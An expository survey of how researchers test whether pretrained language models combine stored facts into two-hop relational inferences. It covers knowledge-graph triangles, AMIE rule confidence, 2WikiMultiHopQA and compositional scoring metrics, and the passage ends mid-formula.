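# Compositional and Transitive Relational Reasoning in Pretrained Language Models

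## Facts, relations and the step from A to C

Relational reasoning means working out how two things are related from how each is related to a third. If Ben is Ada's father and Clara is Ben's wife, then Clara is probably Ada's mother, though she could be a stepmother. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from a very large body of text, and in doing so it learns many facts like the first two. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing whether it also infers facts like the third when they do not appear in its training text.

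The studies write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, (Ada, father, Ben) means that Ada's father is Ben. A knowledge graph is a database of such triples, in which each person, place or thing is a node and each relation is a labelled link between nodes. The studies usually use Wikidata, Wikipedia's free companion database. In such a graph, a "father" link leads from Ada to Ben, and a "spouse" link leads from Ben to Clara. Each link is called a hop, and Ben, who connects Ada to Clara, is called the bridge entity.

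To test a model on a triple, a researcher turns it into a cloze query, a sentence with a blank, such as "Ada's father is ____". A two-hop query describes the bridge entity without naming it, as in "The spouse of Ada's father is ____". In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built 45,595 such prompts from Wikidata, including "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They treat each relation as a function and evaluate the inner one first: singer(Superstition) = Stevie Wonder, then mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. Because a function has one value, they used only facts with a single answer, or at least a single well-known one.

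### Three inferences, often under one name

The step from A to C comes in three forms.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive relation | (A, r, B) and (B, r, C) | (A, r, C) | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails |
| Composite relation | (A, r1, B) and (B, r2, C) | (A, r3, C) | Ben is Ada's father and Clara is his wife, so Clara is Ada's mother |
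| Unnamed composition | (A, r1, B) and (B, r2, C) | C, as the answer to a description | With the same premises, the spouse of Ada's father is Clara |

If a transitive relation holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Is a kind of" is transitive, like "faster than". A spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal, so a spaniel is a kind of mammal. A composite relation chains two relations into a third that has its own name. An unnamed composition has no such name, or the question doesn't use it, so stating the conclusion requires spelling out the chain of relations.

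Researchers use these terms loosely. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, give one general rule of composition, in which (e, r, f) and (f, s, g) together give (e, t, g). Their example of the leopards and snails is transitive, since r, s and t are all "faster than". But their artificial training text draws r, s and t at random from 500 relations, so the three almost never coincide and the experiment does not test transitivity. Mruthyunjaya, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs*, illustrate composite relations with father, spouse and mother, but then describe the test as one of "the transitive property", which neither fatherhood nor marriage has.

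This distinction matters because the three inferences make different demands on a model. Suppose a model has assigned each animal a number for its speed. It can then correctly compare a leopard with a snail using only their two numbers, without chaining together comparisons that involve the sheep. Its answers will still be transitive, because if rank(A) > rank(B) and rank(B) > rank(C), then rank(A) > rank(C). Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* that this is a property of real numbers.

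A single number can't do this for father and spouse, where the answer is one particular person. It doesn't even work for every transitive relation. "Is a kind of" leaves most pairs unordered (a spaniel is not a kind of oak, and an oak is not a kind of spaniel), but a single scale would still put one above the other. Ranking also fails for relations that run in a circle. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) describes a task called transverse patterning, which adds to an ordinary ordering the premise that the last item beats the first, so that no consistent ranking exists.

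Some evidence suggests that pretrained models hold ranks of this kind. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, examined the internal activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for digits, size adjectives and months. Position along one internal axis correlated with true rank at about 0.81 for digits but only 0.41 for months, which is roughly what one would expect, since December is next to January. Singh did not test whether the model uses this axis when it compares two items.

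Composite relations have a different weakness, which is that a model may have seen the answer in training, since "Ada's mother is Clara" is an ordinary sentence. Kassner and colleagues had this problem when they turned from artificial text to real facts. A web search for the exact phrase "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" returned 54,800 hits, and "indonesia's capital is jakarta" returned 1,290. They concluded that nobody could tell whether a model that gets both directions right inferred one from the other or memorised both.

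Unnamed compositions are the better test because people rarely write sentences like "the spouse of Ada's father is Clara". But a model can sometimes answer even these without composing the two facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give a query that asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which is also where she was born, so a model could get it from her name alone without working out the year. A route like this, which reaches C without the bridge entity, is a shortcut.

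### What training asks of a model

Two training methods produced most of the models in this literature. A masked model, such as BERT (Google, 2018), learns by filling in words that the training procedure has hidden at random, using the text on both sides. For a text w₁, …, w_N it estimates the probability of a hidden word w_i given all the others. An autoregressive model, such as those of the GPT series, sees only what came before. It builds the probability of a whole text as a product, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

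p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

In a sentence like "Dante was born in ____ in the year 1265", a masked model can use the date as a clue, but an autoregressive model can use only "Dante was born in". Tests of autoregressive models therefore put the answer at the end of the prompt.

Neither method directly trains a model to make inferences. Suppose one training document contains "Ben is Ada's father" and another contains "Ben married Clara". Training improves the model's prediction of each sentence, but neither sentence directly trains it to complete "Ada's mother is". If the model still predicts "Clara", that is a by-product of training, and only experiments can show whether it happens. Laboratory versions of the problem can be misleading. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, note that controlled two-hop studies train their models to predict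 only the answer, while real language models learn to predict every token.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model can draw a fact from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or from the prompt. Completing "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" without further context requires two facts from the weights. If the prompt first states both premises, that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that Lula is his mother, the model only needs to connect them. Kassner and colleagues leave the premises out at test time because people, too, draw inferences from things they learned long ago without having them repeated.

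Where the facts are located seems to affect which method a model uses to reason about an ordering. Psychologists already had a way to identify the method, because they had faced the same question with animals. Pigeons, rats and monkeys that learn to choose A over B, B over C and so on will choose correctly between items they have never seen together. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* sets out two explanations. If the animal works through the premises one by one, distant pairs should be harder, because each extra step adds a chance of error. (At 95% reliability per step, all six steps in a chain are correct about 74% of the time.) If the animal has arranged the items along a mental line, distant pairs should be easier, because items far apart on the line are harder to confuse. Accuracy generally rises with distance, a pattern known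 as the symbolic distance effect.

In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for both patterns in people and language models. Forty people learned an order of seven items, and their accuracy on these items rose with distance. On new items, with the premises displayed on the screen, accuracy fell with distance and people took longer over distant pairs. The language models first compared items using facts from training, such as countries' populations. They then compared people with made-up heights, for whom the prompt gave only the neighbouring comparisons. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance on the facts from training and fell with distance on the facts in the prompt. This is consistent with models using stored ranks for facts from training and chaining for facts in the prompt. However, the other three models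 broke the pattern, and earlier studies had found accuracy rising with distance even when the premises were in the prompt.

Putting the premises in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will chain them either. Russin and colleagues use an example in which Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, and the question is whether Leo is taller than Zoe. If the question always concerns the two ends of the line, a model can answer from one premise, because Leo is the taller one in the only sentence that mentions him and so must be the tallest. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests orderings of up to 1,024 names with this sort of question and acknowledges that a model can succeed without reconstructing the chain.

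A model can also supply the missing premise itself by writing a chain of thought, that is, intermediate steps before the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" If a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono", the bridge entity, John Lennon, is already in the text when the model has to name the spouse, so only a one-hop question remains. A model that must answer "Yoko Ono" immediately has to rely on latent composition, which means getting from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to Ono inside the network, before it produces the first word of the answer.

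The two abilities are separate, but a model can use them together. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that can take two hops within each written step could reason twice as deep as a model that takes one, in a chain of the same length.

### Testing one fact at a time

Cloze queries became a standard test of knowledge after *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the LAMA collection. In the paper, a model knows a subject-relation-object triple if it can fill in the object of a sentence that expresses the triple. The largest part of LAMA covers 41 Wikidata relations with up to 1,000 facts each. Each relation has one handwritten template, like "[subject] was born in ____", and only facts with a single-token object are included. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words, and its answer counts as correct if the right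 word comes first.

BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of these facts, though nobody had trained it to answer such questions. A system built to extract facts from the relevant sentences scored 33.8% with generous help, and a rule that always gives the most common object for each relation, whatever the subject, scored 22.0%. BERT-large reached 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one object, such as "capital of", but only 24.3% on many-to-many relations, barely above the rule. Petroni and colleagues warned that a right answer might reflect only that the words often occur together.

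The best autoregressive model in the study, Transformer-XL, scored 18.3%. This is weak evidence about the training method, because Transformer-XL was trained on 103 million words and BERT on 3.3 billion. All the scores are also lower bounds, since a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that more varied prompts raised BERT's results, as did adding a relevant passage to the prompt.

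LAMA scores each triple separately, so its scores don't show whether a model can infer one fact from others. A model may complete "Ada's mother is ____" correctly by recalling a sentence or by combining two remembered facts, and it gets the same score either way. A model that correctly completes "Ada's father is ____" and "Ben's wife is ____" may still fail to combine the two facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the usual name for this failure, the compositionality gap, to work by Press and colleagues in 2023.

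A model can recall single facts almost perfectly and still be almost unable to combine them. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) asked questions of the form "What is the birthday of X's friend?", with the friend drawn from a set of 100,000 people. For a held-out group, models that could name the friend and give the friend's birthday still failed to put the two together. *Physics of Language Models* found much the same with birth years in models trained on ordinary text. With no background text in the prompt, every model answered one-hop questions correctly at least 99.1% of the time, but most were near random guessing on the two-hop version. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. These models are small by the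 standards of 2026, so the result may not carry over to the strongest ones.

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues concluded that a test has to keep related triples together. In their scheme, (Ada, father, Ben), (Ben, spouse, Clara) and (Ada, mother, Clara) would form one test item, and the model's answer to the third would count only if it got the other two right.

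## Finding composite triples in a knowledge graph

To find groups of triples like this one, Mruthyunjaya and colleagues searched T-REx (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018). This dataset aligns 11 million Wikidata triples, covering 642 relations, with 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts, the summaries that open each article. Since language models usually train on Wikipedia, a model has probably read something about any fact in T-REx, so a wrong answer is less likely to mean that the fact was missing from its training text.

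The matching is imprecise. The software finds the names of entities in a text, looks up which Wikidata triples connect them, and treats the text as expressing those triples. The *T-REx* website shows a sample record for Andorra, which matches (Andorra, official language, Catalan) to the first sentence of the abstract. That sentence mentions "Catalan" only to introduce the country's name in Catalan, and the abstract gives the official language in a later sentence.

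### From triples to closed triangles

The search for composite triples has four steps:

1. Pick the ten most common categories of entity, using Wikidata's "instance of" relation. They included politicians, mathematicians, actors and locations. (Wikidata files people under "human" and lists "politician" as an occupation, so the researchers presumably drew on occupations too.)
2. For entities in these categories, collect cases where the graph holds (A, r1, B), (B, r2, C) and also (A, r3, C).
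3. Group these cases by predicate combination, meaning the pair of relations r1 and r2, such as father then spouse.
4. Take 100 composite facts from each frequent combination. If no combination is frequent, take 1,000 at random.

For Ada, the second step follows her "father" link to Ben and Ben's "spouse" link to Clara, then checks whether any link leads directly from Ada to Clara. If it finds one, such as "mother", the three triples form a closed triangle.

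The resulting set has 50,488 triples, 43,214 entities and 118 predicates. At three triples per triangle, that would be about 16,800 triangles, yet Mruthyunjaya and colleagues say each of their nine benchmarks has "approximately 1000 examples". Most likely, the full set was a pool from which they sampled the examples they gave to the models. Their asymmetry benchmark also suggests sampling, since it has 8,993 triples but every model's score on it is a multiple of 0.1%, as it would be with 1,000 test items.

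The figure of 118 predicates is also doubtful. The same table gives an average of 45.16 triples per predicate, but 50,488 divided by 118 is about 428. An average of 45.16 would fit 1,118 predicates, which is more than T-REx contains. Perhaps the column counts predicate combinations in this row, and 118 is missing a digit.

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues built a separate set of paths with no direct link from A to C. They picked 50 random entities from each popular category, followed two links from each one, and again sampled by how common the predicate combination was. Where no combination was common, they took ten random paths per entity. One example path goes from a musician to their record label and then to the label's founder, with no single relation connecting the musician to the founder. The path set has 9,106 triples and 225 predicates. The two relations in a path must differ, which excludes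 chains such as father then father. A third set, for hierarchy, chains two "subclass of" links and so covers a transitive relation.

Unlike the composite set, the path set contains no third fact for the model to infer, so it can only show whether the model knows both links.

### Why a triangle is weaker than a rule

A closed triangle shows that three facts are true together, but not that two of them imply the third. Suppose Ada works at the University of Vienna, the university is in Vienna, and Ada was born in Vienna. These facts form a closed triangle, but a person's workplace doesn't determine their birthplace, so a model given only the first two facts could at best make a good guess at the third.

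Sampling by frequency doesn't remove such cases. Many people work in the city where they were born, so this combination would count as frequent in a large graph. To judge it, one would also have to count the people who work in one city and were born in another, who form no triangle. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues made this kind of comparison for symmetric relations such as "sibling", accepting a relation as symmetric only if at least half of its triples also appeared in reverse. They set no such minimum for composites.

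### Measuring a rule with AMIE

Rule mining supplies the missing count. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, in *AMIE* (2013), introduced a system that takes a knowledge graph and returns rules such as:

father(x, z) ∧ spouse(z, y) ⇒ mother(x, y)

In words, if x's father is z and z's spouse is y, then x's mother is y. The part before the arrow is the body of the rule, and the part after it is the head. AMIE starts with the head, mother(x, y), then adds father(x, z), which introduces a new person, and spouse(z, y), which connects that person to y. It discards any rule that accounts for less than 1% of the facts in the head relation, and it outputs a longer rule only if it is more reliable than the shorter one it extends.

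Three measures describe how good a rule is. Writing # for "the number of pairs (x, y) such that", they are:

support = # father(x, z) ∧ spouse(z, y) ∧ mother(x, y), for some z

standard confidence = support ÷ # father(x, z) ∧ spouse(z, y), for some z

partial-completeness confidence = support ÷ # father(x, z) ∧ spouse(z, y) ∧ mother(x, y′), for some z and some y′

The last formula differs from the second only in mother(x, y′), which requires the graph to name some mother for x, whoever she is.

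A hypothetical graph contains 1,000 pairs of a child and the wife of the child's father, with one wife per father. The graph also includes a mother for 620 of these children, and for 558 of them the mother is the father's wife. Support is 558, standard confidence is 558/1,000, or 55.8%, and partial-completeness confidence is 558/620, or 90%.

The gap comes from the 380 children with no recorded mother, whom standard confidence counts as failures of the rule. Galárraga and colleagues point out that knowledge graphs like these hold only positive statements, so a missing fact isn't necessarily false. Their alternative assumes that if a graph gives any value of a relation for a subject, it gives all of them. Under this assumption, the 62 children with a different recorded mother count against the rule, and the 380 don't count either way.

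This is reasonable for mothers, since a child normally has only one on record, but it is still an extrapolation. The 90% figure is right only if the rule holds as often for children without a recorded mother as for the others. If the recorded mothers are correct, the true share among all 1,000 pairs could be from 55.8%, if the rule fails for all 380 unknown cases, to 93.8%, if it holds for all of them.

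A search for closed triangles would return the 558 matches but omit the 62 counterexamples. A model that always predicted that the father's wife is the child's mother would therefore make no mistakes on the resulting test.

Real rules do much worse than the invented one. On YAGO2, a knowledge graph with about 948,000 facts, AMIE found 138 rules in under four minutes. Galárraga and colleagues then used the rules to predict facts that YAGO2 lacked. They checked these predictions against a newer version of the graph and, where that didn't settle the matter, compared a sample of 30 per rule with Wikipedia. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where three of the four worked, published the results for individual rules. The table shows four of those that chain two relations from A to C:

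| Rule | Standard confidence | Partial-completeness confidence | New predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is married to B, B has child C ⇒ A has child C | 56.1% | 56.1% | 33.3% |
| A is married to B, B lives in C ⇒ A lives in C | 33.7% | 69.9% | 75.0% |
| A lives in B, B has capital C ⇒ A lives in C | 18.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
| A lives in B, B is located in C ⇒ A lives in C | 17.8% | 17.8% | 89.7% |

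The last two rules have almost the same confidence, but one is usually wrong and the other usually right. The wrong one infers that someone who lives in France lives in Paris, which may well be false. The other infers that someone who lives in Lyon lives in France, which is true but often missing from the graph because the city already implies it. Partial-completeness confidence doesn't correct for this omission. Anyone who satisfies the body of the rule already has a recorded home, so the measure treats that person's list of homes as complete and counts the missing country as an error. With samples of about 30, the individual percentages are rough, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

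The two measures also agree for the rule about children, for a similar reason. Because a child has few parents and a parent may have many children, AMIE applies the completeness assumption to the child. Every child in the body of this rule already has one recorded parent, B, so AMIE treats the child's list of parents as complete. The rule did worse on new predictions than on recorded facts. One likely reason is that when the graph names only one of two spouses as a parent, the other is more often a step-parent.

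Across all the rules, the newer measure was still more useful for finding new facts. The ten rules with the highest partial-completeness confidence gave about 135,000 new predictions, of which 39% were correct. The top 30 by standard confidence gave 113,000, of which 32% were correct. Most predictions were wrong under either ranking, and Galárraga and colleagues saw them as candidates for a person or another program to check.

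High confidence can also rest on very few cases. A rule that applies three times and succeeds three times scores 100%. In *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) cut down the rules mined by AnyBURL, a system that finds rules by taking random walks through a graph. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, they kept the best 1% of rules under each measure. The rules with the highest support reached the correct answer for 71.9% of test queries, while those with the highest partial-completeness confidence reached it for only 6.2%. When the high-confidence rules did reach the correct answer, they ranked it closer to the top. Eiter and colleagues suggest combining the two measures, which would also be a sensible way to choose triangles for a test, since sampling by frequency uses only something like support.

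A rule can pass all these tests and still describe a coincidence in the data. *Rule2Text* (2025), which used a 2024 release of AMIE, gives an example from the knowledge graph Freebase: if a rocket engine uses hydrogen peroxide as its oxidizer, then NPO Energomash made it. That conclusion doesn't follow from the meanings of "oxidizer" and "manufacturer", whereas the rule that a father's father is a grandfather does follow from what its words mean.

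### The 28 rules of 2WikiMultiHopQA

Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, worked in the opposite direction, from rules to facts. They checked rules from AMIE by hand and kept 28 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions about facts in Wikipedia and Wikidata. In the table below, each entry in the right-hand column gives the second relation, followed by the relation the chain yields.

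| First relation | Second relation → result |
|---|---|
| father | father → paternal grandfather; mother → paternal grandmother; spouse → mother/stepmother; child → sibling; sibling → uncle/aunt |
| mother | mother → maternal grandmother; father → maternal grandfather; spouse → father/stepfather; child → sibling; sibling → uncle/aunt |
| spouse | spouse → co-husband/co-wife; father → father-in-law; mother → mother-in-law; sibling → sibling-in-law; child → child/stepchild |
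| child | child → grandchild; sibling → child; mother → wife; father → husband; spouse → child-in-law |
| sibling | sibling → sibling; spouse → sibling-in-law; mother → mother; father → father |
| doctoral student | educated at → employer; field of work → field of work |
| doctoral advisor | employer → educated at; field of work → field of work |

With rules like these, the graph doesn't need to contain the third triple. Abraham Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and her father was James Hanks, so Ho and colleagues could ask for Lincoln's maternal grandfather. Wikidata has no relation called "maternal grandfather", so a search for closed triangles would miss this case.

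The dataset has 86,979 questions based on unnamed compositions, such as "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?", but only 7,478 based on the 28 rules.

Some rules are more reliable than others. A father's father is always the paternal grandfather. But the rules that conclude "mother/stepmother" or "child/stepchild" each allow two results, because a marriage doesn't settle who a child's parents are. The academic rules are even less reliable. A doctoral advisor's employer is often the university where the student studied, but an advisor may have worked at several universities. For rules like this one, Ho and colleagues looked up the conclusion in Wikidata before using it.

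Ho and colleagues also dropped some good rules for practical reasons. For example, a person's place of birth and the country it lies in usually indicate the person's nationality, but Wikipedia biographies tend to state nationality outright, so a reader wouldn't need the second step. The researchers also required that the paragraph about A not mention C. Later studies that test models without giving them a text to read go further and remove pairs of A and C that occur together in training text.

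### Remarriage, missing links and several right answers

Suppose Ben and Clara had a daughter, Ada, then divorced, and Ben married Dora. The chain "father, then spouse" leads from Ada to both Clara and Dora, but only Clara is her mother. If the graph lists both marriages, a program can detect the ambiguity and drop the question. If it lists only the second, the chain leads only to Dora, so the question appears to have a single answer, which is wrong.

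Parents who never married cause the opposite problem. Galárraga and colleagues give an example in which the graph lists François and Ségolène as Flora's parents but has no marriage link between them. Both parental facts are correct, but no chain through "spouse" connects them. In such a case, neither a program nor a language model can recover the mother by combining facts.

Some chains end at the entity they started from. For example, the child of Ada's father may be Ada herself, and the spouse of a person's spouse is usually that person. AnyBURL avoids this by requiring every variable in a rule to stand for a different entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a real-world dataset that also leaves out every path that starts and ends at the same entity.

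A question may also have several right answers, such as "Who is her grandchild?" when a woman's three children each have children. Ho and colleagues used only relations with one value in Wikidata, and they say this is why they have few rule-based questions. This filter relies on much the same assumption as AMIE's newer measure. If a person has three children but Wikidata lists only one, the filter lets an ambiguous question through.

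Some evidence suggests that many such questions do get through. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes a set of longer chains, three to five hops, built from the triples behind 2WikiMultiHopQA. The procedure kept only single-valued relations, excluded pairs such as the spouse of a mother, and allowed no entity to appear twice. One language model wrote the questions and checked that each had a unique answer that followed from the passages. When a second model repeated the check, only 62% of the questions passed, compared with 98% in a parallel set built from links between Wikipedia pages. Some of the failures may be due to the second model's mistakes or to bad wording, but the difference suggests that chains of triples are harder to turn into clear questions.

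The text may also fail to support a triple, as in the Andorra record. In one case, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the Wikipedia sentence that mentions both names describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues filtered out many such cases, then checked 100 of the remaining examples by hand and found mismatches in 8. These questions are unanswerable in a reading test. A language model that answers from its weights may have learned the fact elsewhere, so the mismatch makes it less certain that the model's training text contained the fact.

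### Facts that change with time

Many relations in these datasets, unlike parentage, can change over time. The sample record from T-REx gives a triple's subject, relation and object and its position in the text, but no date. If a country's head of state has changed since the data was collected, the stored answer is out of date, and a model that correctly gives the current name counts as wrong.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes 82,020 two-hop Wikidata chains built from 29 relations. In about 11% of the chains, the second relation is head of state, chief executive officer or chief operating officer, which can change over time. Spouse, employer and owner can also change, so the true share of changeable facts is higher.

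Chaining makes the problem worse, because the two facts may come from different years. Suppose Ada worked for a company until 1995 and Dora became its chief executive in 2020. A graph without dates still connects Ada to Dora through "employer" and "chief executive officer", so Dora becomes the answer to "Who is the chief executive of Ada's employer?", although that answer was never correct. Checking the links one at a time wouldn't catch the error, because each was true at some point. Avoiding it would require comparing the dates and keeping only chains whose links were true at the same time, or using only permanent relations such as father and place of birth.

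### Mining methods of 2025 and 2026

Newer rule miners still build on the search for triangles. *MPRM* (2025) describes a system that takes each fact in a graph and searches from both entities for other paths between them. It turns each path into a rule and computes the rule's confidence. When the paths have two links, this is a search for closed triangles with the reliability score that a plain triangle search lacks.

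Other systems allow rules that are more than simple chains. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) covers rules whose bodies branch or contain loops, and scores them by support and both kinds of confidence. Extra conditions could help with exceptions. For example, the rule with the body "Ben is Ada's father and Clara is Ben's wife" could also require that the graph list Ada as Clara's child, which would exclude most stepmothers. But the added fact nearly reveals the answer, so the longer rule would be a worse test of composition.

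Among the newer question sets, the main concern has been to get enough chains without making them predictable. The dataset in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* comes from a large extract of Wikidata. Its construction begins with people who have many links in both directions, because they make good bridge entities. Each person gets a score:

score = (links in × links out) ÷ (links in + links out)

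Someone with 10 links in and 10 out scores 5, while someone with 100 in and 1 out scores only about 1, despite having about five times as many links in total. The 100 highest-scoring people and all their neighbours form a dense graph of 14,995 entities and 176 relations. The method takes two-hop paths from this graph, whether or not a direct link connects the two ends.

Two further filters make guessing harder. One limits any single answer to 20% of the paths for each pair of relations, and the other drops pairs with fewer than ten different answers. Without such limits, a model could learn the usual answer for a pair of relations and ignore the person in the question. The sampling method of Mruthyunjaya and colleagues caps the number of facts per predicate combination, but not how often the same answer appears within each combination.

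*ConRAG* (2026) reverses the task by taking existing multi-hop questions, keeping only the two ends of each chain, A and C, and asking how they are related. The correct answer is the original chain, including the bridge entity, so the model has to produce the intermediate step. But two entities can be connected in more than one way. For example, a married couple may also have worked for the same company. If the answer key contains only the marriage, a model that gave the company as the connection would be marked wrong even though its answer was true.

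## Scoring composition apart from knowledge

A model that can't name Ada's mother may not know who her father is or whom he married. Or it may know both facts but fail to combine them, and only this is a failure of composition. To isolate such failures, researchers ask the model for the two premises separately, then score only the cases where it gets both right. Three scores work this way, differing in how the model is asked for the conclusion and how thoroughly the premises are checked.

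### The compositional metric

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues turn each triangle of facts into three cloze queries. They write res₁, res₂ and res₃ for the results on (A, r1, B), (B, r2, C) and (A, r3, C), with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is:

compositional metric = (res₁ ∧ res₂ ∧ res₃) ÷ (res₁ ∧ res₂)

The symbol ∧ means "and". A triangle scores 1 if the model gets all three answers right, and 0 if it gets both premises right but the conclusion wrong. If the model misses a premise, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, so the triangle presumably drops out of the average. The average over the remaining triangles is how often the model knows the conclusion when it knows both premises.

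Suppose a test has 1,000 triangles like Ada's. A model names both the father and his wife in 40 of them, and also names the mother in 8 of those 40. Its score is 8/40, or 20%. The other 960 triangles don't affect the score, even if the model names the mother in hundreds of them.

The researchers tested two large models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and three small ones: BERT-base, RoBERTa-base (a version of BERT with improved training) and T5-base, which generates text to fill a gap. They reworded each query with a paraphrasing program, made further variants with random synonyms, and counted the best answer across all the wordings. The top-1 criterion requires the right answer to be the model's first choice, while top-3 and top-5 require it only to be among the first three or five. GPT-4 has only top-1 scores, because the setting that made its answers most accurate also made its alternatives less varied.

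The table gives top-1 / top-3 / top-5 scores in percent. The last two columns show related tests of "subclass of" chains and of paths with no direct link from A to C.

| Model | Composite triples | "Subclass of" chains | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.00 / 42.55 / 50.00 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 7.03 / 7.82 / 8.25 |
| RoBERTa | 10.00 / 52.00 / 52.94 | 0 / 25.00 / 68.18 | 1.83 / 3.19 / 4.47 |
| T5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 14.29 / 33.33 | 0 / 1.33 / 3.96 |
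| GPT-3 | 5.56 / 48.15 / 50.88 | 20.69 / 49.51 / 53.79 | 10.47 / 15.76 / 21.00 |
| GPT-4 | 20.45 / – / – | 28.57 / – / – | 6.37 / – / – |

The top-1 scores for composite triples probably rest on very few cases. The smallest counts that produce these percentages are 1 of 5 for BERT, 1 of 10 for RoBERTa, 1 of 18 for GPT-3 and 9 of 44 for GPT-4. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues don't state these counts, and any multiple, such as 2 of 10 for BERT, would fit equally well. But if hundreds of triangles had qualified, four fractions this simple would be a surprising coincidence. The researchers also compared the models on the denominators of their scores, and GPT-4 was far ahead, which is consistent with 44 qualifying triangles against 5, 10 and 18. BERT's count is the least certain because the researchers averaged its accuracy over the tokens in multi-token answers, so a triangle might receive a fractional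 score.

If BERT's score is 1 of 5, one more correct answer would have doubled it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to above 70%. The order of the models therefore means little. Mruthyunjaya and colleagues write in their introduction that BERT outperforms GPT-4 on composition, but GPT-4 is ahead by 0.45 points in their table, and their discussion of the results lists composition among the tests on which larger models do better.

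The looser criteria include more cases (at least 47 for BERT and 27 for GPT-3 at top-3), and at top-5 BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 all score between 50% and 53%. But these criteria relax the premises as well as the conclusion. At top-5, a model that ranks the right father fifth counts as knowing him, and it gets credit for composition even if it ranks the right mother fifth. Taking the best answer over many wordings also gives a model more chances to be right by luck. The three smaller models were tested on every wording, while GPT-3 and GPT-4 were tested on ten each.

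### Recall or inference?

Even with thousands of qualifying triangles, the score wouldn't show that a model had inferred anything, because the third query is still an ordinary one-hop question that a model can answer from memory. A model that has read about a family may simply tend to know all of its members.

A useful control would be to compute the same share for the triangles that the metric leaves out:

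difference = (share of conclusions known when the model knows both premises) − (share known when it lacks at least one)

In the example above, the model named the mother in 8 of the 40 triangles where it knew both premises. If it also named her in 192 of the other 960, both shares would be 20%, and knowing the premises would have made no difference. If it named her in only 48, the second share would be 5%. That would be some evidence of composition but would not prove it, since all three facts about a famous family are likely to be in print. One would also have to compare families of similar fame.

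Mruthyunjaya and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing the popularity of entities in the cases GPT-4 got entirely right with that in the benchmarks as a whole. The distributions were much the same, which they took as a sign that GPT-4 wasn't relying only on remembered facts. But they measured popularity in the T-REx graph, which is only a rough guide to how often a particular fact appears in text. The comparison also doesn't separate cases with known premises from the rest, so it can't show whether the premises helped.

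*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) gives a reason to want the control. Models sometimes answered its multilingual two-hop questions correctly despite getting a sub-question wrong, which is direct evidence that a right answer doesn't always depend on the premises. They also failed up to 18% of the two-hop questions after answering both sub-questions correctly. The metric would count only this second type of case.

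### Chains of classes and paths without a conclusion

Mruthyunjaya and colleagues use the same formula for two-step "subclass of" chains. If a model knows that a spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal, the score depends on whether it also completes the statement that a spaniel is a kind of mammal. At top-1, GPT-4 scored 28.57% and GPT-3 scored 20.69%, while the three smaller models scored 0. The smallest counts that would give the two GPT percentages are 2 of 7 and 6 of 29, so the gap between these models could easily be chance.

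The test may also penalise a model for knowing the premise. "A spaniel is a kind of ____" can be correctly completed with "dog", the premise, or "mammal", the conclusion. If the two queries have nearly the same wording, a model whose first choice is "dog" gets the premise right but the conclusion wrong. Allowing three or five guesses leaves room for both answers, which might be why RoBERTa's score rises from 0 with one guess to 25% with three and 68% with five. The researchers suggest instead that RoBERTa may have a good grasp of hierarchy but lack factual knowledge.

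The path score has a different denominator:

paths metric = (res₁ ∧ res₂) ÷ (res₁ ∨ res₂)

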